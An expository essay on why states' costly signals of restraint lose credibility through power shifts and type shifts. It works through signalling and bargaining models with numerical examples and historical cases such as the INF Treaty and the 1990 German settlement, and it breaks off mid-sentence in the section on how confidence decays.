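# Why Costly Signals of Restraint Lose Credibility: Shifts in Power and Shifts in Type

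## What a costly signal of restraint is and why a rival might believe it

In international relations, a costly signal is an act or pledge that one state uses to convince another of something the other cannot see for itself. It is convincing because the state gives up or risks something by making it. Most of the research is about how states show that they really would carry out a threat to fight. A smaller body of work is about how they signal restraint, which means choosing not to use an advantage to threaten another state's survival or vital interests. A state that intends to show restraint may badly want its rivals to know this in advance, since a rival that expects an attack may arm, look for allies or strike first.

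Promises of restraint have to last longer than most threats, which are usually tested within the crisis that produced them. A promise not to dominate has to hold for years. In that time the state that made it may grow much stronger, its leaders or aims may change, or the rival may come to judge the state differently even though it has not changed.

### The receiver's problem

The sender is the state that promises restraint, and the receiver is the rival that has to decide whether to believe it. The receiver does not know the sender's type, meaning whether it is aggressive and would exploit an advantage if it had one, or restrained and would not. Either type can say "we will not attack you" without giving anything up. A restrained state would mean it, but an aggressive state would say it too, because a calm rival is an easier target. The receiver therefore learns nothing about the sender's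 type from the promise. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk.

The sender needs to make a credible commitment. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals while it develops advanced AI, defines a commitment as a pledge to do or not do something in the future, and calls it credible if adversaries believe the state will uphold it. Game theory has a stricter test, which requires adversaries to believe the pledge because keeping it will be in the state's own interest when the time comes. Real governments may believe pledges that don't meet this stricter test.

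Whether a receiver can learn a state's type from a signal depends on which types would send it. Game theorists look for equilibria, outcomes in which neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour alone. In a separating equilibrium, restrained states send the signal and aggressive states do not, so the receiver can infer a state's type from its behaviour. In a pooling equilibrium, both types behave alike and the receiver learns nothing about type. A free promise of peace leads to pooling because both types would make it.

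### Informing and binding

Most real signals fall somewhere between perfect separation and perfect pooling, and Bayes' rule gives the amount that a receiver should learn from them. Suppose the receiver starts out thinking there is a 40 per cent chance that the sender is restrained. Suppose also that 90 per cent of restrained states would make some expensive gesture, say scrapping a class of offensive weapons, and that only 30 per cent of aggressive states would. The receiver then sees the gesture. Its new estimate is the share of all gesture-makers who are restrained:

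(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.54 = 0.67

The rival's estimate that the sender is restrained has risen from 40 to 67 per cent. Without the gesture, it would have fallen to about 9 per cent, because few restrained states would fail to make it. That drop is a large part of why an aggressive state might make the sacrifice needed to imitate a restrained one. If 90 per cent of both types would make the gesture, seeing it would leave the estimate at 40 per cent.

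The gesture is informative only because of the gap between 90 and 30, and being costly does not create that gap by itself. If aggressive states would make the gesture just as readily, perhaps because they have even more to gain from a calm rival, the rival learns nothing from it. The cost has to deter aggressive states more than restrained ones. Scrapping offensive weapons can do that, since a state that never meant to attack loses less by giving them up.

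A signal can also protect the receiver without revealing the sender's type. Suppose an aggressive sender would gain 10 units from attacking, but arranges for an attack to bring a penalty of 12 units, such as lost trade or forfeited assets. It then prefers to keep its pledge not to attack. Both types make the pledge and keep it, which is pooling, so the receiver still thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it faces an aggressive state, even though it is safe from attack. If the penalty were only 8 units, the aggressive sender would still attack.

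The scrapped weapons are an informing signal so far as they change the receiver's estimate of the sender's type. The penalty of 12 is a binding signal. With an informing signal, the receiver relies on the sender's character, and the sender may be as free to attack as before. A binding signal works through the sender's weighing of gain against penalty, so the receiver has to judge correctly how much an attack would be worth to the sender and whether the penalty is larger. Patell and Guest make the same distinction between conveying information and shaping the choices that a state will later face. They add that one signal often does both, since a state that has convinced others of its good intentions has a reputation to lose.

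The idea of binding goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. In the 1950s, the United States needed to make others believe that it would go to war over distant interests, and Schelling argued that a state can make its commitments more credible by tying its own hands (Reiter, 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*).

### Kinds of cost

The usual terms for these costs come from the political scientist James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), which distinguishes sinking costs from tying hands. A leader sinks costs by incurring them at the outset, for instance to mobilise troops, and ties hands by arranging to incur them only after breaking the commitment, typically because voters at home would punish the reversal ("audience costs"). Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, treats sunk costs as signalling and tied hands as commitment, which earlier writers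 had often confused. This distinction is close to the one between informing and binding.

Fearon wrote mainly about resolve, so tying hands in his model penalizes backing down from a fight. To signal restraint, it must penalize attacking instead.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two kinds of cost differ both in when they fall and in whether they depend on the sender's later conduct. The sender incurs sunk costs now, whatever it does later, and tied-hands costs later, only if it breaks its word. Timing and dependence on conduct can vary separately, which gives four combinations, and Quek named the two that Fearon had left out. The sender incurs installment costs in the future whatever it does, and reducible costs now, though it can recover these by keeping its word. The examples below apply the scheme to restraint.

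| Kind of cost | When it falls | Depends on later conduct? | Example for a state promising restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | A large one-off payment to the rival to settle an old border claim |
| Tied-hands | Later | Yes | A public pledge that would disgrace the government if it attacked |
| Installment | Later | No | Paying every year for foreign inspectors at its own bases |
| Reducible | Now | Yes | Assets placed with a third party, which returns them only if the state keeps its promise |

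Only costs that depend on a state's later conduct can restrain it. A state that has already paid the border settlement has the same reasons to attack or not to attack as it had before, so the payment can at most give the rival information about the state. The same is true of the inspectors' salaries if the state will pay them either way. Often it could stop paying, and Quek notes that installment costs like these are believable only if something ties the state's hands so that it keeps paying. A rival may also discount installment costs just because they lie in the future.

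Reducible costs are the hardest to adapt to signalling restraint. Quek's examples all concern willingness to fight. A government that builds bomb shelters recovers part of the expense through lower losses if war comes, so the shelters make its threat more believable. Patell and Guest reverse this with the escrow arrangement in the last row of the table, where the state recovers its stake by staying peaceful. They concede that escrow on this scale is well outside ordinary policy.

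Purely sunk costs are rare, as Fearon himself thought. Even mobilisation, the stock example, also changes who would win a war. A state that scraps missiles loses what it spent on them, which is a sunk cost, but scrapping them also makes it harder for the state to attack until it can rebuild, and this affects its later choices.

### What people find credible

Quek also ran an experiment on the four kinds of cost, with 1,707 American adults recruited online over two days in December 2017. They all read about two invented countries in a territorial dispute, one of which threatens war unless the other withdraws. Quek randomly assigned each participant to one kind of cost and one of three levels of cost (0, 2, or 10 on a scale from 0 to 10). Participants then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were as follows.

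| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied-hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, a low cost did not raise credibility, and the small dips in the middle column are not statistically significant. A high cost clearly raised credibility for sunk costs and raised it more modestly for tied hands. For installment costs, the difference between no cost and high cost could easily be due to chance (p = 0.147). Only reducible costs raised credibility at every step. Quek connects the failure of low-cost signals to Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may give the sender away by showing that the sender was unwilling to bear a higher cost.

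The steep line for reducible costs deserves some caution. A cost of zero is the same in all four versions, yet the ratings in the first column range from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording of each scenario must have affected people's ratings even when there was no cost. At the high cost level, reducible and tied-hands costs are rated almost the same. Comparisons within a row are sound because participants were randomly assigned to cost levels, but comparisons between rows are weaker evidence.

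A bigger limitation for this subject is that Quek tested threats, and people may not weigh a costly promise of peace in the same way. The participants were also members of the public judging Country X and Country Z, and a national security council might respond differently, although Quek cites one study in which an elite sample responded much as the general public did. An earlier set of games by Quek is more discouraging. Players with more resolve sank costs more often, but receivers gave way equally often whether or not they had seen the signal. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, who concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible.

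### Kydd's reassurance game

Andrew Kydd developed the standard formal account of reassurance. He asked whether two states that both want peace, but suspect each other of wanting conquest, can escape the security dilemma, in which each state arms for its own safety and thereby frightens the other. Offensive realists, a school of international relations theorists, hold that they generally cannot, because a state can almost never be confident of another's intentions and has to assume the worst. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that they can, provided that trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to run risks for the sake of mutual cooperation.

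Yoder and Haynes (2020) use simple payoffs for the game in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. Each state is both sender and receiver, and chooses to cooperate or defect.

| Outcome for the state | Payoff if restrained | Payoff if aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects while the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates while the other defects | −1 | −1 |

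Being cheated hurts both types equally, but the restrained state most wants mutual cooperation, while the aggressive state most wants to exploit a partner that cooperates. With these numbers, a restrained state in a single round should cooperate only if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to be restrained.

Kydd added an earlier round with the same payoffs multiplied by a factor, α, which sets how much is at stake in that round. Let t be the initial trust, the probability that the other side is restrained. An aggressive state that cooperates in round one to look restrained gives up α whatever its partner does. In return, it may be able to exploit a trusting partner in round two, which is worth 2 with probability t. It therefore has nothing to gain from imitating a restrained state once α is at least 2t. A restrained state that cooperates in round one gains α + 2 if its partner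 is restrained, including the gains from cooperation in round two, and loses α if its partner is aggressive. If t is below one half, a restrained state will cooperate in round one as long as α is no more than 2t/(1 − 2t).

The separating equilibrium exists between these two limits. When trust is one third, any opening stakes from 0.67 to 2 will produce it. If the stakes are lower, aggressive states also cooperate at least some of the time, so the gesture is much weaker evidence of restraint. If they are higher, even restrained states won't risk the first move. Some range exists at every level of trust greater than zero, which is the basis for Kydd's claim that genuine security-seekers can always reassure each other if they choose the right first step. But when trust is 5 per cent, the range runs only from 0.10 to about 0.11, and it is hard to believe that a foreign ministry could set the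 stakes that precisely.

Yoder and Haynes tested the game in a laboratory at Purdue University, where 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, played for small sums and produced 8,046 observations. The mechanism worked in the direction Kydd proposed. At the lowest opening stakes, restrained players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves; at the highest, they made nearly 85 per cent. Pairs of restrained players cooperated most in round two after middling opening stakes, but much less than the theory implies. With initial trust at one third, such pairs ended in needless conflict 60 to 80 per cent of the time even at middling stakes. Students playing for a dollar represent governments poorly, but the experimenters had deliberately made conditions easy for the theory, so the low cooperation is evidence against its optimistic predictions about deeply distrustful rivals.

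### Gorbachev's arms cuts

Kydd applied the model to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, whose case has become the usual example of successful reassurance. Early in 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that any deal on medium-range missiles in Europe also cover the American missile-defence programme. On 8 December he and President Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Under the treaty, the two countries gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, 2,692 in total (Brookings 2016). The Soviet Union destroyed roughly two missiles for every American one. A year later, at the United Nations, Gorbachev announced that he would withdraw forces from Eastern Europe without asking for anything in return.

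These steps fit the middle of Kydd's range fairly well. A Soviet leadership bent on intimidating Western Europe would have wanted to keep those missiles and troops. A leadership that wanted a quieter border could give them up and still have its intercontinental missiles if the West took advantage. The National Security Archive (2019), which published documents from the 1987 talks, highlights proposals, mostly Soviet, for deeper cuts and more intrusive inspections than the treaty contained. A government that planned to cheat would have had reason to avoid inspectors, although an offer carries little risk if the other side is likely to refuse it.

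It is harder to tell how much the arms cuts themselves persuaded anyone, because Gorbachev was also releasing dissidents and easing emigration in the same years, and Western governments noticed that too. Scholars also disagree about how far the persuasion went. *The End of the Cold War*, a chapter published by Yale University Press, examines whether the two leaderships ever trusted each other or stayed uncertain throughout the same episodes, from the early Soviet initiatives to the cuts in conventional forces. A state can welcome a concession and benefit from it without changing its view of the state that made it.

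In 2017 Russia began deploying a cruise missile that violated the treaty, and the United States formally withdrew on 2 August 2019, as Stephan Kieninger recounts. The Soviet Union had dissolved more than 25 years earlier.

The basic models rule out such changes. In Kydd's game, each state's type is fixed and both rounds have the same payoff structure, so a partner that proves restrained in round one is still restrained in round two and has no new powers it might be tempted to use. In Fearon's, the sender's type is also fixed, and only the signal itself can change the military balance. Later theorists, including Yoder and Haynes, have added shifts in power to the reassurance game.

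In February 2026, Patell and Guest, of the research institutes GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, named the two problems that arise when these assumptions fail. In the power shift problem, a penalty or a record of good behaviour that is meaningful at today's balance of power may mean little once the sender is far stronger. In the type shift problem, the sender's disposition can change after the signal, because new leaders take over or the old ones change their minds. Patell and Guest acknowledge that the reasoning about shifting power goes back to earlier work on why states fight wars that both would rather avoid.

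## Power shifts: when a state outgrows its promise

A power shift is a change in relative power that alters what a state could gain by breaking its word, or what others could do about it. One country's economy may outgrow its rival's over thirty years, or its engineers may build a weapon that nobody else has. Doubt falls mainly on a state that promises restraint before it becomes stronger. A state that has dominated its neighbours for decades raises less doubt, because it has had plenty of chances to attack them and they have seen what it did.

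As a state grows stronger, it can come to gain more from breaking its promise than it would lose. A penalty of 12 units deters an aggressive sender that would gain 10 from an attack, but not one whose army has grown enough to gain 20. The penalty can also shrink relative to the state's wealth. Patell and Guest point out that sums that look very large today might seem trivial to a country that advanced AI had made far richer.

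The states that were supposed to punish a betrayal may lose the means to do it. A threat to cut off trade is serious for a country that depends on its neighbours' goods, but the threat weakens once the neighbours depend on that country. Governments usually hold each other to account through repeated dealings, which works only if the injured party will have a later chance to retaliate. As Patell and Guest note, a state with a large enough advantage might leave its rivals no such chance.

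Growth also lowers the value of a state's record of restraint. A weak state that leaves its neighbours alone may be peaceful, or it may simply know that it would lose a war. Its conduct is therefore better evidence of how it behaves when weak than of how it will behave once it is strong, which is what its neighbours need to know.

A promise can lose credibility in these ways even before the state grows. A rival that expects that growth will discount the promise immediately, and may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage.

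### Powell's argument: war without misunderstanding

Even if each side knows exactly what the other wants and how strong it will become, the two can fail to agree on terms that would avoid a war harmful to both, as Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

Powell considers two states that divide a stream of benefits, such as the revenue from a disputed territory. Each knows everything relevant about the other. Each can go to war to lock in an expected share of the stream, but war destroys some of the value, so there is always a division that both would prefer to fighting. However, they cannot bind themselves to a division in later years, and the share each could take by force changes over time.

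To avoid war, a state that is weak now but rising must offer its stronger rival at least as much as the rival could get by fighting today. It can hand over everything in the current period, but anything more has to come from promises about later periods. Once it is strong, the rising state won't accept less than it could then take by force. The rival knows this, so it disregards any promise that would leave the rising state with less. If the most the rising state can hand over now, plus the promises the rival can believe, is worth less than fighting today, the rival attacks.

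To write this down, let B be the value of the whole stream, with the benefits in each period worth 1, and let δ (the discount factor) be the value today of one unit next period. Let M₁(t) and M₂(t) be what the rising and the declining state could secure by fighting at time t. The most that the rising state can credibly offer is 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)]. If M₂(t) is larger than this, peace breaks down. Powell rearranges the inequality as follows:

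δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side measures how much the rising state's power grows from one period to the next. The right side is the bargaining surplus, what the two states together would save by not fighting. War follows when the shift in power is larger than the surplus.

### A worked example

Suppose δ is 0.9. A prize of 1 per period is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The declining state has a 0.7 chance of winning a war today, the winner takes the whole stream, and war reduces each side's payoff by 1. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to the declining state.

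Now suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls to 0.3 next period and stays there. If it waits, it can at best get the whole prize this period, worth 1 unit. After that, its stronger rival has to concede only what the declining state could still get by fighting, or 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2, which is worth 1.8 today because it comes a period later. Waiting therefore yields at most 2.8, and the declining state attacks. If its chance falls only to 0.68, waiting yields 1 + 0.9 × (6.8 − 1), or about 6.2, and it keeps the peace.

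These figures assume that the rising state, once strong, demands the most it can get. Powell's condition is more favorable to the declining state because it allows for the largest concession the rising state would prefer to war. With that concession, the declining state keeps everything both sides save by not fighting.

| Declining state's chance of winning next period | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting if the rising state drives a hard bargain | Value of waiting if the rising state concedes the most it would |
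|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 0.68 | 6 | 6.2 | 8.0 |

The large shift leads to war under either assumption. The rising state's power grows by 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4, which is more than the surplus of 10 − (2 + 6) = 2.

The rising state would be much better off if it could make a binding promise. If the two states fight today, the declining state gets 6 and the rising state gets 2. Suppose the rising state gave up the whole prize this period and then took about 0.44 of it in every later period. The declining state would still get 6, but the rising state would get 4. However, a state that could secure 0.6 per period by force has no reason to settle for 0.44 unless the penalty for breaking its promise is large enough.

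This result depends on several assumptions. Both states foresee the shift and agree on its size. The rising state can't slow it, and the declining state can do so only by going to war. The most important assumption for restraint is that neither state is restrained. Each takes whatever its power allows, so it keeps a promise only when doing so serves its interests. A declining state that thought its rival might be content with 0.44 would have some reason to wait, and Kydd's reassurance game is about how it could come to think so.

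The destructiveness of war also matters. In a version Powell works through, where war destroys a fraction d of the prize and both states are very patient, the declining state attacks if its chance of winning will drop by more than d/(1 − d). A drop of more than 25 percentage points is enough if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, but no drop is large enough if war would destroy half of it. By this reasoning, two countries that could ruin each other with nuclear weapons should tolerate very large shifts in power, as long as the weaker one still expects to be able to retaliate.

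A concession can cause a shift in power. A state that hands over a mountain pass to show goodwill becomes easier to attack, and the rival may use its new position to demand more. Fearon found that states can avoid war through a series of concessions as long as each one changes the military balance smoothly. Powell shows that a sudden jump in the balance can lead to war, though the jump must be fairly large if war destroys part of the prize. A state that disarms to signal restraint also risks giving up so much that it can no longer resist the next demand.

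Better information can make war more likely. In the 1930s, Britain did not know how far Hitler's ambitions went, and it made a series of concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After Germany occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, Britain grew more confident that it faced an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy, and war became more likely. Powell thinks a purely informational account of war gives an odd reading of this history, since it implies that the two countries would have settled if Britain had known what Hitler wanted.

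### Why hostile rising states behave well

Most rivals are less certain of each other's aims than the states in Powell's model, so a signal can still change the receiver's mind. But shifting power gives hostile states a reason to send the same signals as peaceful ones, as Yoder (2026) explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*.

A declining state wants to learn a rising state's intentions early, while it can still act on them. If it decides that the rising state is hostile, it can form alliances against it, restrict its trade or even attack. A hostile rising state that seizes territory now would reveal its intentions and provoke this opposition before it has grown stronger. It does better to cooperate while it grows and pursue its aims later. A peaceful rising state also cooperates, so the declining state can no longer use cooperation to tell the two apart.

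An expected rise in the sender's power can make the same gesture much less convincing. In the earlier example, scrapping offensive weapons raised the receiver's estimate that the sender was restrained from 40 to 67 per cent, because only 30 per cent of aggressive states would do it. If the sender is about to become much stronger, perhaps 80 per cent of aggressive states would do it, since it gives them years to grow undisturbed. Scrapping the same weapons then raises the estimate only to 43 per cent.

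Cooperation still rules out a few possibilities. Yoder notes that in models of reassurance, the greediest states want the prize so much that they would rather try to take it now and face opposition than wait. A rising state that has cooperated for years is therefore probably not one of these, but it may still be hostile and patient.

Bad behaviour also becomes harder to interpret. In the late nineteenth century the United States was a rising, protectionist power, and Britain could not easily tell whether it opposed the open world economy that Britain preferred or was merely content to let Britain bear the burden of maintaining it. The two countries also quarrelled over issues in the Western Hemisphere that mattered far more to Washington than to London. Once American power had settled these in Washington's favour, the two countries' aims on the larger questions proved mostly compatible.

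As a state grows stronger, its threats may become easier to believe even as its reassurances become harder to believe. A rising state that threatens to fight over a disputed province will be even more willing to fight later, when its chances are better. If it doesn't care enough to fight, it has good reason to back down for now and return to the matter when it is stronger, so a rising state that stands firm today is probably serious. A declining state may well become unwilling to carry out threats it has made, but this matters less, since a rising rival does best to wait in any case.

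Yoder's main example is how American observers read China after the Cold War. In the early 2000s, China had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the existing order. Some observers pointed out that this proved very little, because a China with hostile aims would also have cooperated with American-led institutions to avoid containment and keep its economy growing. The United States hedged, competing with China in ways that stopped well short of preventive war.

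China later became more assertive. Yoder describes its move from a policy of hiding its capabilities and biding its time to "striving for achievement", with open claims over Taiwan and the South China Sea. If the argument is right, a state that had been concealing its aims would act this way. But a state would act in much the same way if new leaders had brought new aims, or if it had always cared about these particular claims and now had the means to press them. The example shows convincingly why American observers were uncertain, but it can't establish that China was misrepresenting itself.

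### Pushing back a little

The receiver can influence how much it learns. *Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder 2019) models a declining state that applies limited containment short of war, and finds that this makes the rising state's cooperation more credible.

Suppose, for example, that a hostile rising state could seize an island worth 4, but its rival would then contain it, leaving it only 3 from later expansion. Seizing the island would bring it 7 in total. If it behaves well and the rival leaves it alone, later expansion will bring it 8, so it behaves well. Now suppose the rival applies mild containment from the start, whatever the rising state does, so that waiting would bring only 6. The hostile state then seizes the island. A state that never wanted the island still leaves it alone, so its good behaviour has become evidence of peaceful aims.

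In Yoder's model, these signals are informative enough to dissuade the declining state from preventive war even when the shift in power is large. *Putting Yourself Out There*, a conference paper by Schram and Yoder, reaches a similar result in a model where the rising state's own choices determine how much its power grows. In this model, having limited responses available prevents war and lets the rising state communicate its aims by holding back.

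This is a good reply to the claim that shifting power makes reassurance hopeless, and Yoder repeats it in 2026 to keep readers from overstating the problem. But hedging subjects a peaceful rising state to containment it has done nothing to deserve, so states with compatible aims end up competing to some extent. Hedging also helps only when the declining state is uncertain about the rising state's aims. In the 2019 model, preventive war remains rational when the declining state knows that those aims conflict with its own, which is the situation Powell described.

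Biding time also requires patience, and some governments are more patient than others. Suppose that waiting five years would triple what a hostile state could seize. If it discounts future gains by 10% a year, the tripled prize is worth about 1.8 times the present one, so it waits. A government under pressure at home may discount them by 40% a year. The tripled prize is then worth less than a quarter of the present one, so it strikes now. *A Question of Costliness* (Haynes 2019) studies what happens when the receiver doesn't know how patient the sender is.

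Haynes's historical case is Germany under Kaiser Wilhelm II. By 1890 Wilhelm wanted overseas colonies and a fleet that could challenge the British navy, but until 1897 his government hid these aims and stayed on good terms with Britain. It then began a large naval building programme. The timing is puzzling because Britain was declining and would soon be fighting a costly war in South Africa, so Germany might have gained by waiting longer. Haynes argues that the rise of the Social Democrats at home left Wilhelm needing quick successes abroad to keep his supporters happy.

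Short time horizons can thus make cooperation more credible, since an impatient hostile state is less willing to make sacrifices now for an advantage later. Haynes finds that under other conditions they make it less credible, because they encourage hedging and make it harder for a peaceful state to send a convincing signal. The German case is discouraging in one respect, since Britain's evidence was seven years of friendly conduct by a government that already held the aims it later revealed.

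### Where the shift comes from, and how fast it is

In the basic models, states don't choose whether power shifts. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, object that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, which states do choose to make. If a rival can see such an investment, it can threaten to attack before the investment pays off, which deters the build-up and preserves peace. War becomes a danger when the rival can't see the investment. A state may then invest in secret, hoping to present its new strength as an accomplished fact, and the rival, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence.

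A declining state may need little suspicion that its rival is secretly arming before it does better to attack. In the worked example, fighting now is worth 6 to the declining state. Waiting is worth 2.8 if its chance of winning falls to 0.3, and 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 if its chance stays at 0.7. If it can't tell whether its rival is arming, it does better to attack as soon as it thinks the probability of a secret build-up is above about 11 per cent. If its suspicions were accurate on average, nearly nine in ten of the attacks it made at that threshold would fall on a state that wasn't arming.

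This objection narrows Powell's argument but does not refute it. A state that wants others to believe in its restraint can forgo a military build-up and let inspectors confirm that it has. It has much less choice about economic growth, which may increase its military strength as a by-product, and rivals could hardly expect it to give up that growth.

Krainin (2017), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, models shifts that can last any number of periods and finds that slow, persistent shifts can cause preventive war too, sometimes only after a delay. Powell's condition compares one period with the next, so a gradual shift can lead to war without meeting it.

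Suppose the two states in the example are more patient, with a discount factor of 0.99. The prize is now worth 100, and war can cost each side 10. The declining state's chance of winning falls by two percentage points a year, from 0.7 to 0.3 over twenty years. No single year's change comes close to meeting Powell's condition. Yet the declining state could secure 60 by fighting at the start, and the rising state could secure 60 by fighting twenty years later, which is worth about 49 today. These amounts total 109, but there is only 100 to share, so peace can't be certain to last the full twenty years. With the original discount factor of 0.9, the same slow decline would give neither side a reason to fight.

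Slow growth therefore makes a rising state safer to live with only if its rivals don't look far ahead. But a slow shift leaves more time to negotiate, and the states may be able to bargain over the growth itself. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) shows, in a model with complete information, that power shifts never lead to war if states can negotiate over the things that determine their power. States do this when they create demilitarised zones or abandon weapons programmes. The rising state promises to stay weaker than it could have been, which is easier to check than a promise to use its strength with restraint.

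### Germany and NATO in 1990

The settlement on German reunification contained both sorts of promise. Germany was about to gain some 16 million people, while the Soviet Union was losing its hold on Eastern Europe. Moscow still had considerable leverage, with more than 300,000 soldiers in East Germany and legal rights over Germany dating from the Second World War. It was going to give up both and needed reassurance about what would follow.

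Moscow obtained written limits on German power. The Treaty on the Final Settlement with Respect to Germany, signed in Moscow on 12 September 1990, recorded a German commitment to reduce the united country's armed forces to 370,000 within three to four years. Germany also renounced nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Soviet troops were to leave by the end of 1994, after which no foreign forces or nuclear weapons could be stationed in the former East Germany.

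German governments cut their forces to about half the permitted number for their own reasons, so for decades the troop limit did not stop them from doing anything they wanted to do. Germany's compliance, which is often cited as an argument for putting such promises in treaties, is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

On 9 February 1990, the American Secretary of State, James Baker, asked Gorbachev whether he would prefer a united Germany outside NATO, or one inside it with an assurance that the alliance's jurisdiction would not move one inch to the east. Gorbachev replied that any extension of NATO's zone would be unacceptable, and Baker agreed. Within weeks, Washington was instead proposing that all of Germany be in NATO, with a special military status for its eastern part. Gorbachev accepted German membership that summer. The 1990 treaty on German unification did not cover countries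 further east. NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999, and seven more countries in 2004, including three former Soviet republics.

Historians disagree about whether this broke a promise. Mark Kramer, in *The Myth of a No-NATO-Enlargement Pledge to Russia* (2009), argued that no such promise was made. In his account, the conversations were about East Germany, and nobody was negotiating over whether members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance that still included Poland and Hungary, might one day join NATO. The treaty supports Kramer on at least one point. It allowed German units assigned to NATO to move into the former East Germany once the Soviet troops had left, so Moscow had agreed to something that Baker's words, taken literally, ruled out.

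Joshua Shifrinson, in *Deal or No Deal?* (2016), argues that the United States repeatedly gave informal assurances against NATO expansion in 1990, and that Soviet leaders had good reason to rely on them because governments had often treated unwritten understandings as real commitments during the Cold War. He also finds that American officials privately kept open the option of a larger role in Eastern Europe while suggesting to the Soviets that a cooperative settlement was possible. Mary Sarotte, in *Not One Inch* (2021), takes a middle position. In her account, Baker did raise the idea of not expanding NATO, but Washington soon dropped it and Gorbachev never secured it in writing. Gorbachev's recollections can support either side. He said in 2014 that NATO expansion had not come up in 1990, but also that it violated the spirit of the assurances he had received.

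Kramer has the stronger case about what the two sides formally agreed, and Shifrinson about what Soviet leaders could reasonably have understood. The effect of the power shift is easier to see than the existence of a promise. In February 1990, Moscow could have obstructed reunification, so American officials had strong reasons to take its fears seriously. By the end of 1991 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and by 1994 the troops had gone home. Central European governments were asking to join NATO, which made enlargement more attractive. Whatever Baker's words had meant, disregarding them carried no penalty, and Russia could do much less to impose one.

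The German limits were written, precise and easy to check, but they also barred Germany from something it had little wish to do, so the comparison doesn't show that putting a promise in writing made the difference. A treaty banning enlargement would have frustrated several governments and might have come under great strain by 1999.

The ban on foreign forces in eastern Germany is perhaps a better test, since the alliance had more to gain from ignoring it. NATO has not based foreign combat units there, even after admitting Poland, which lies farther east. In October 2024 Russia complained that a new naval headquarters in Rostock, with officers from other NATO countries on its staff, violated the treaty. Germany answered that the headquarters was German. Both governments accepted that the written clause existed but disagreed about what it covered.

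## Type shifts: when the state that gave the promise changes

In June 1887 Germany and Russia secretly agreed that each would, with certain exceptions, stay neutral if the other went to war with a third power. The German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, wanted this Reinsurance Treaty because it gave Russia less reason to ally with France. Kaiser Wilhelm II forced Bismarck out in March 1890. When the three-year treaty expired that June, the new chancellor declined to renew it, although Russia wanted to, and within four years Russia and France were allies. Germany broke no promise, but Russia was now dealing with different people. The balance of power between the two countries had hardly changed from 1887 to 1890, and the Russians had not misread Bismarck.

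A type shift is a real change in a state's disposition after it has sent its signal. In the standard signalling models, the receiver is unsure what the sender is like now. The possibility of a type shift raises a different doubt, because a receiver who is certain that today's government is restrained can still fear that the next one won't be.

No informing signal can remove that fear completely, because such a signal conveys only what the sender knows and the receiver doesn't. The sending state does not know who will govern it in ten years or what they will want.

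### Where the change comes from

New leaders are the most visible source of type shifts. Elections, coups and deaths bring people to power who never made the promise and may have opposed it. A new leader can also be more inclined to restraint than the last, as Gorbachev was when he took over the Soviet leadership in 1985. A change of leader does not always change the state's type, because successors often come from the same circle as the people they replace. Foreign governments seem to allow for this by attaching reputations to states as well as to individual leaders.

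Leaders also change their minds. George W. Bush campaigned in 2000 against using American troops for nation-building, and within three years of taking office he had sent them to Afghanistan and Iraq. Consuelo Thiers, writing for The Loop in April 2022, points to a change in Vladimir Putin's beliefs as a key factor in his decision to wage war on Ukraine. Others would say that Putin had wanted much the same things for years and was waiting for his chance, and an outside observer can't easily tell which is true. A change of mind isn't scheduled, so rivals may notice it only when the leader acts.

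Wright (2025), in *Who will we—and they—be on Day 30 or Day 1000 in deterrence?*, reminds deterrence planners that people are notoriously bad at anticipating their own future decisions. Even a president who sincerely says "I would never do that" may therefore turn out to be wrong.

The third source is power itself. Patell and Guest mention the adage that absolute power corrupts absolutely, and suggest that a rival may expect a state's aims to become more aggressive as it nears dominance. A decisive strategic advantage would let a state secure its preferred outcomes over all rivals and keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest add that no official has ever held that much power. Rivals may therefore assume the worst, because they have no record to judge by.

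A type shift differs from a power shift, in which the state's aims stay the same and only its opportunities grow. The difference is hard to observe. In *Correspondence*, an exchange about what China wants, Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026) argue that even if Beijing's goals have not changed, its tolerance for risk has risen along with its capabilities. China's neighbours would see more clashes after either kind of shift. If China is bolder only because its odds have improved, that is a power shift. If success has made its leaders want more, it is a type shift too, and evidence about their earlier aims is out of date.

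### How confidence decays

Simple arithmetic shows how quickly such changes could wear away a receiver's confidence. Let a be the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive in a given period, and b the chance that an aggressive state turns restrained. If the receiver's belief that the state is restrained now is p₀, its belief about the next period is

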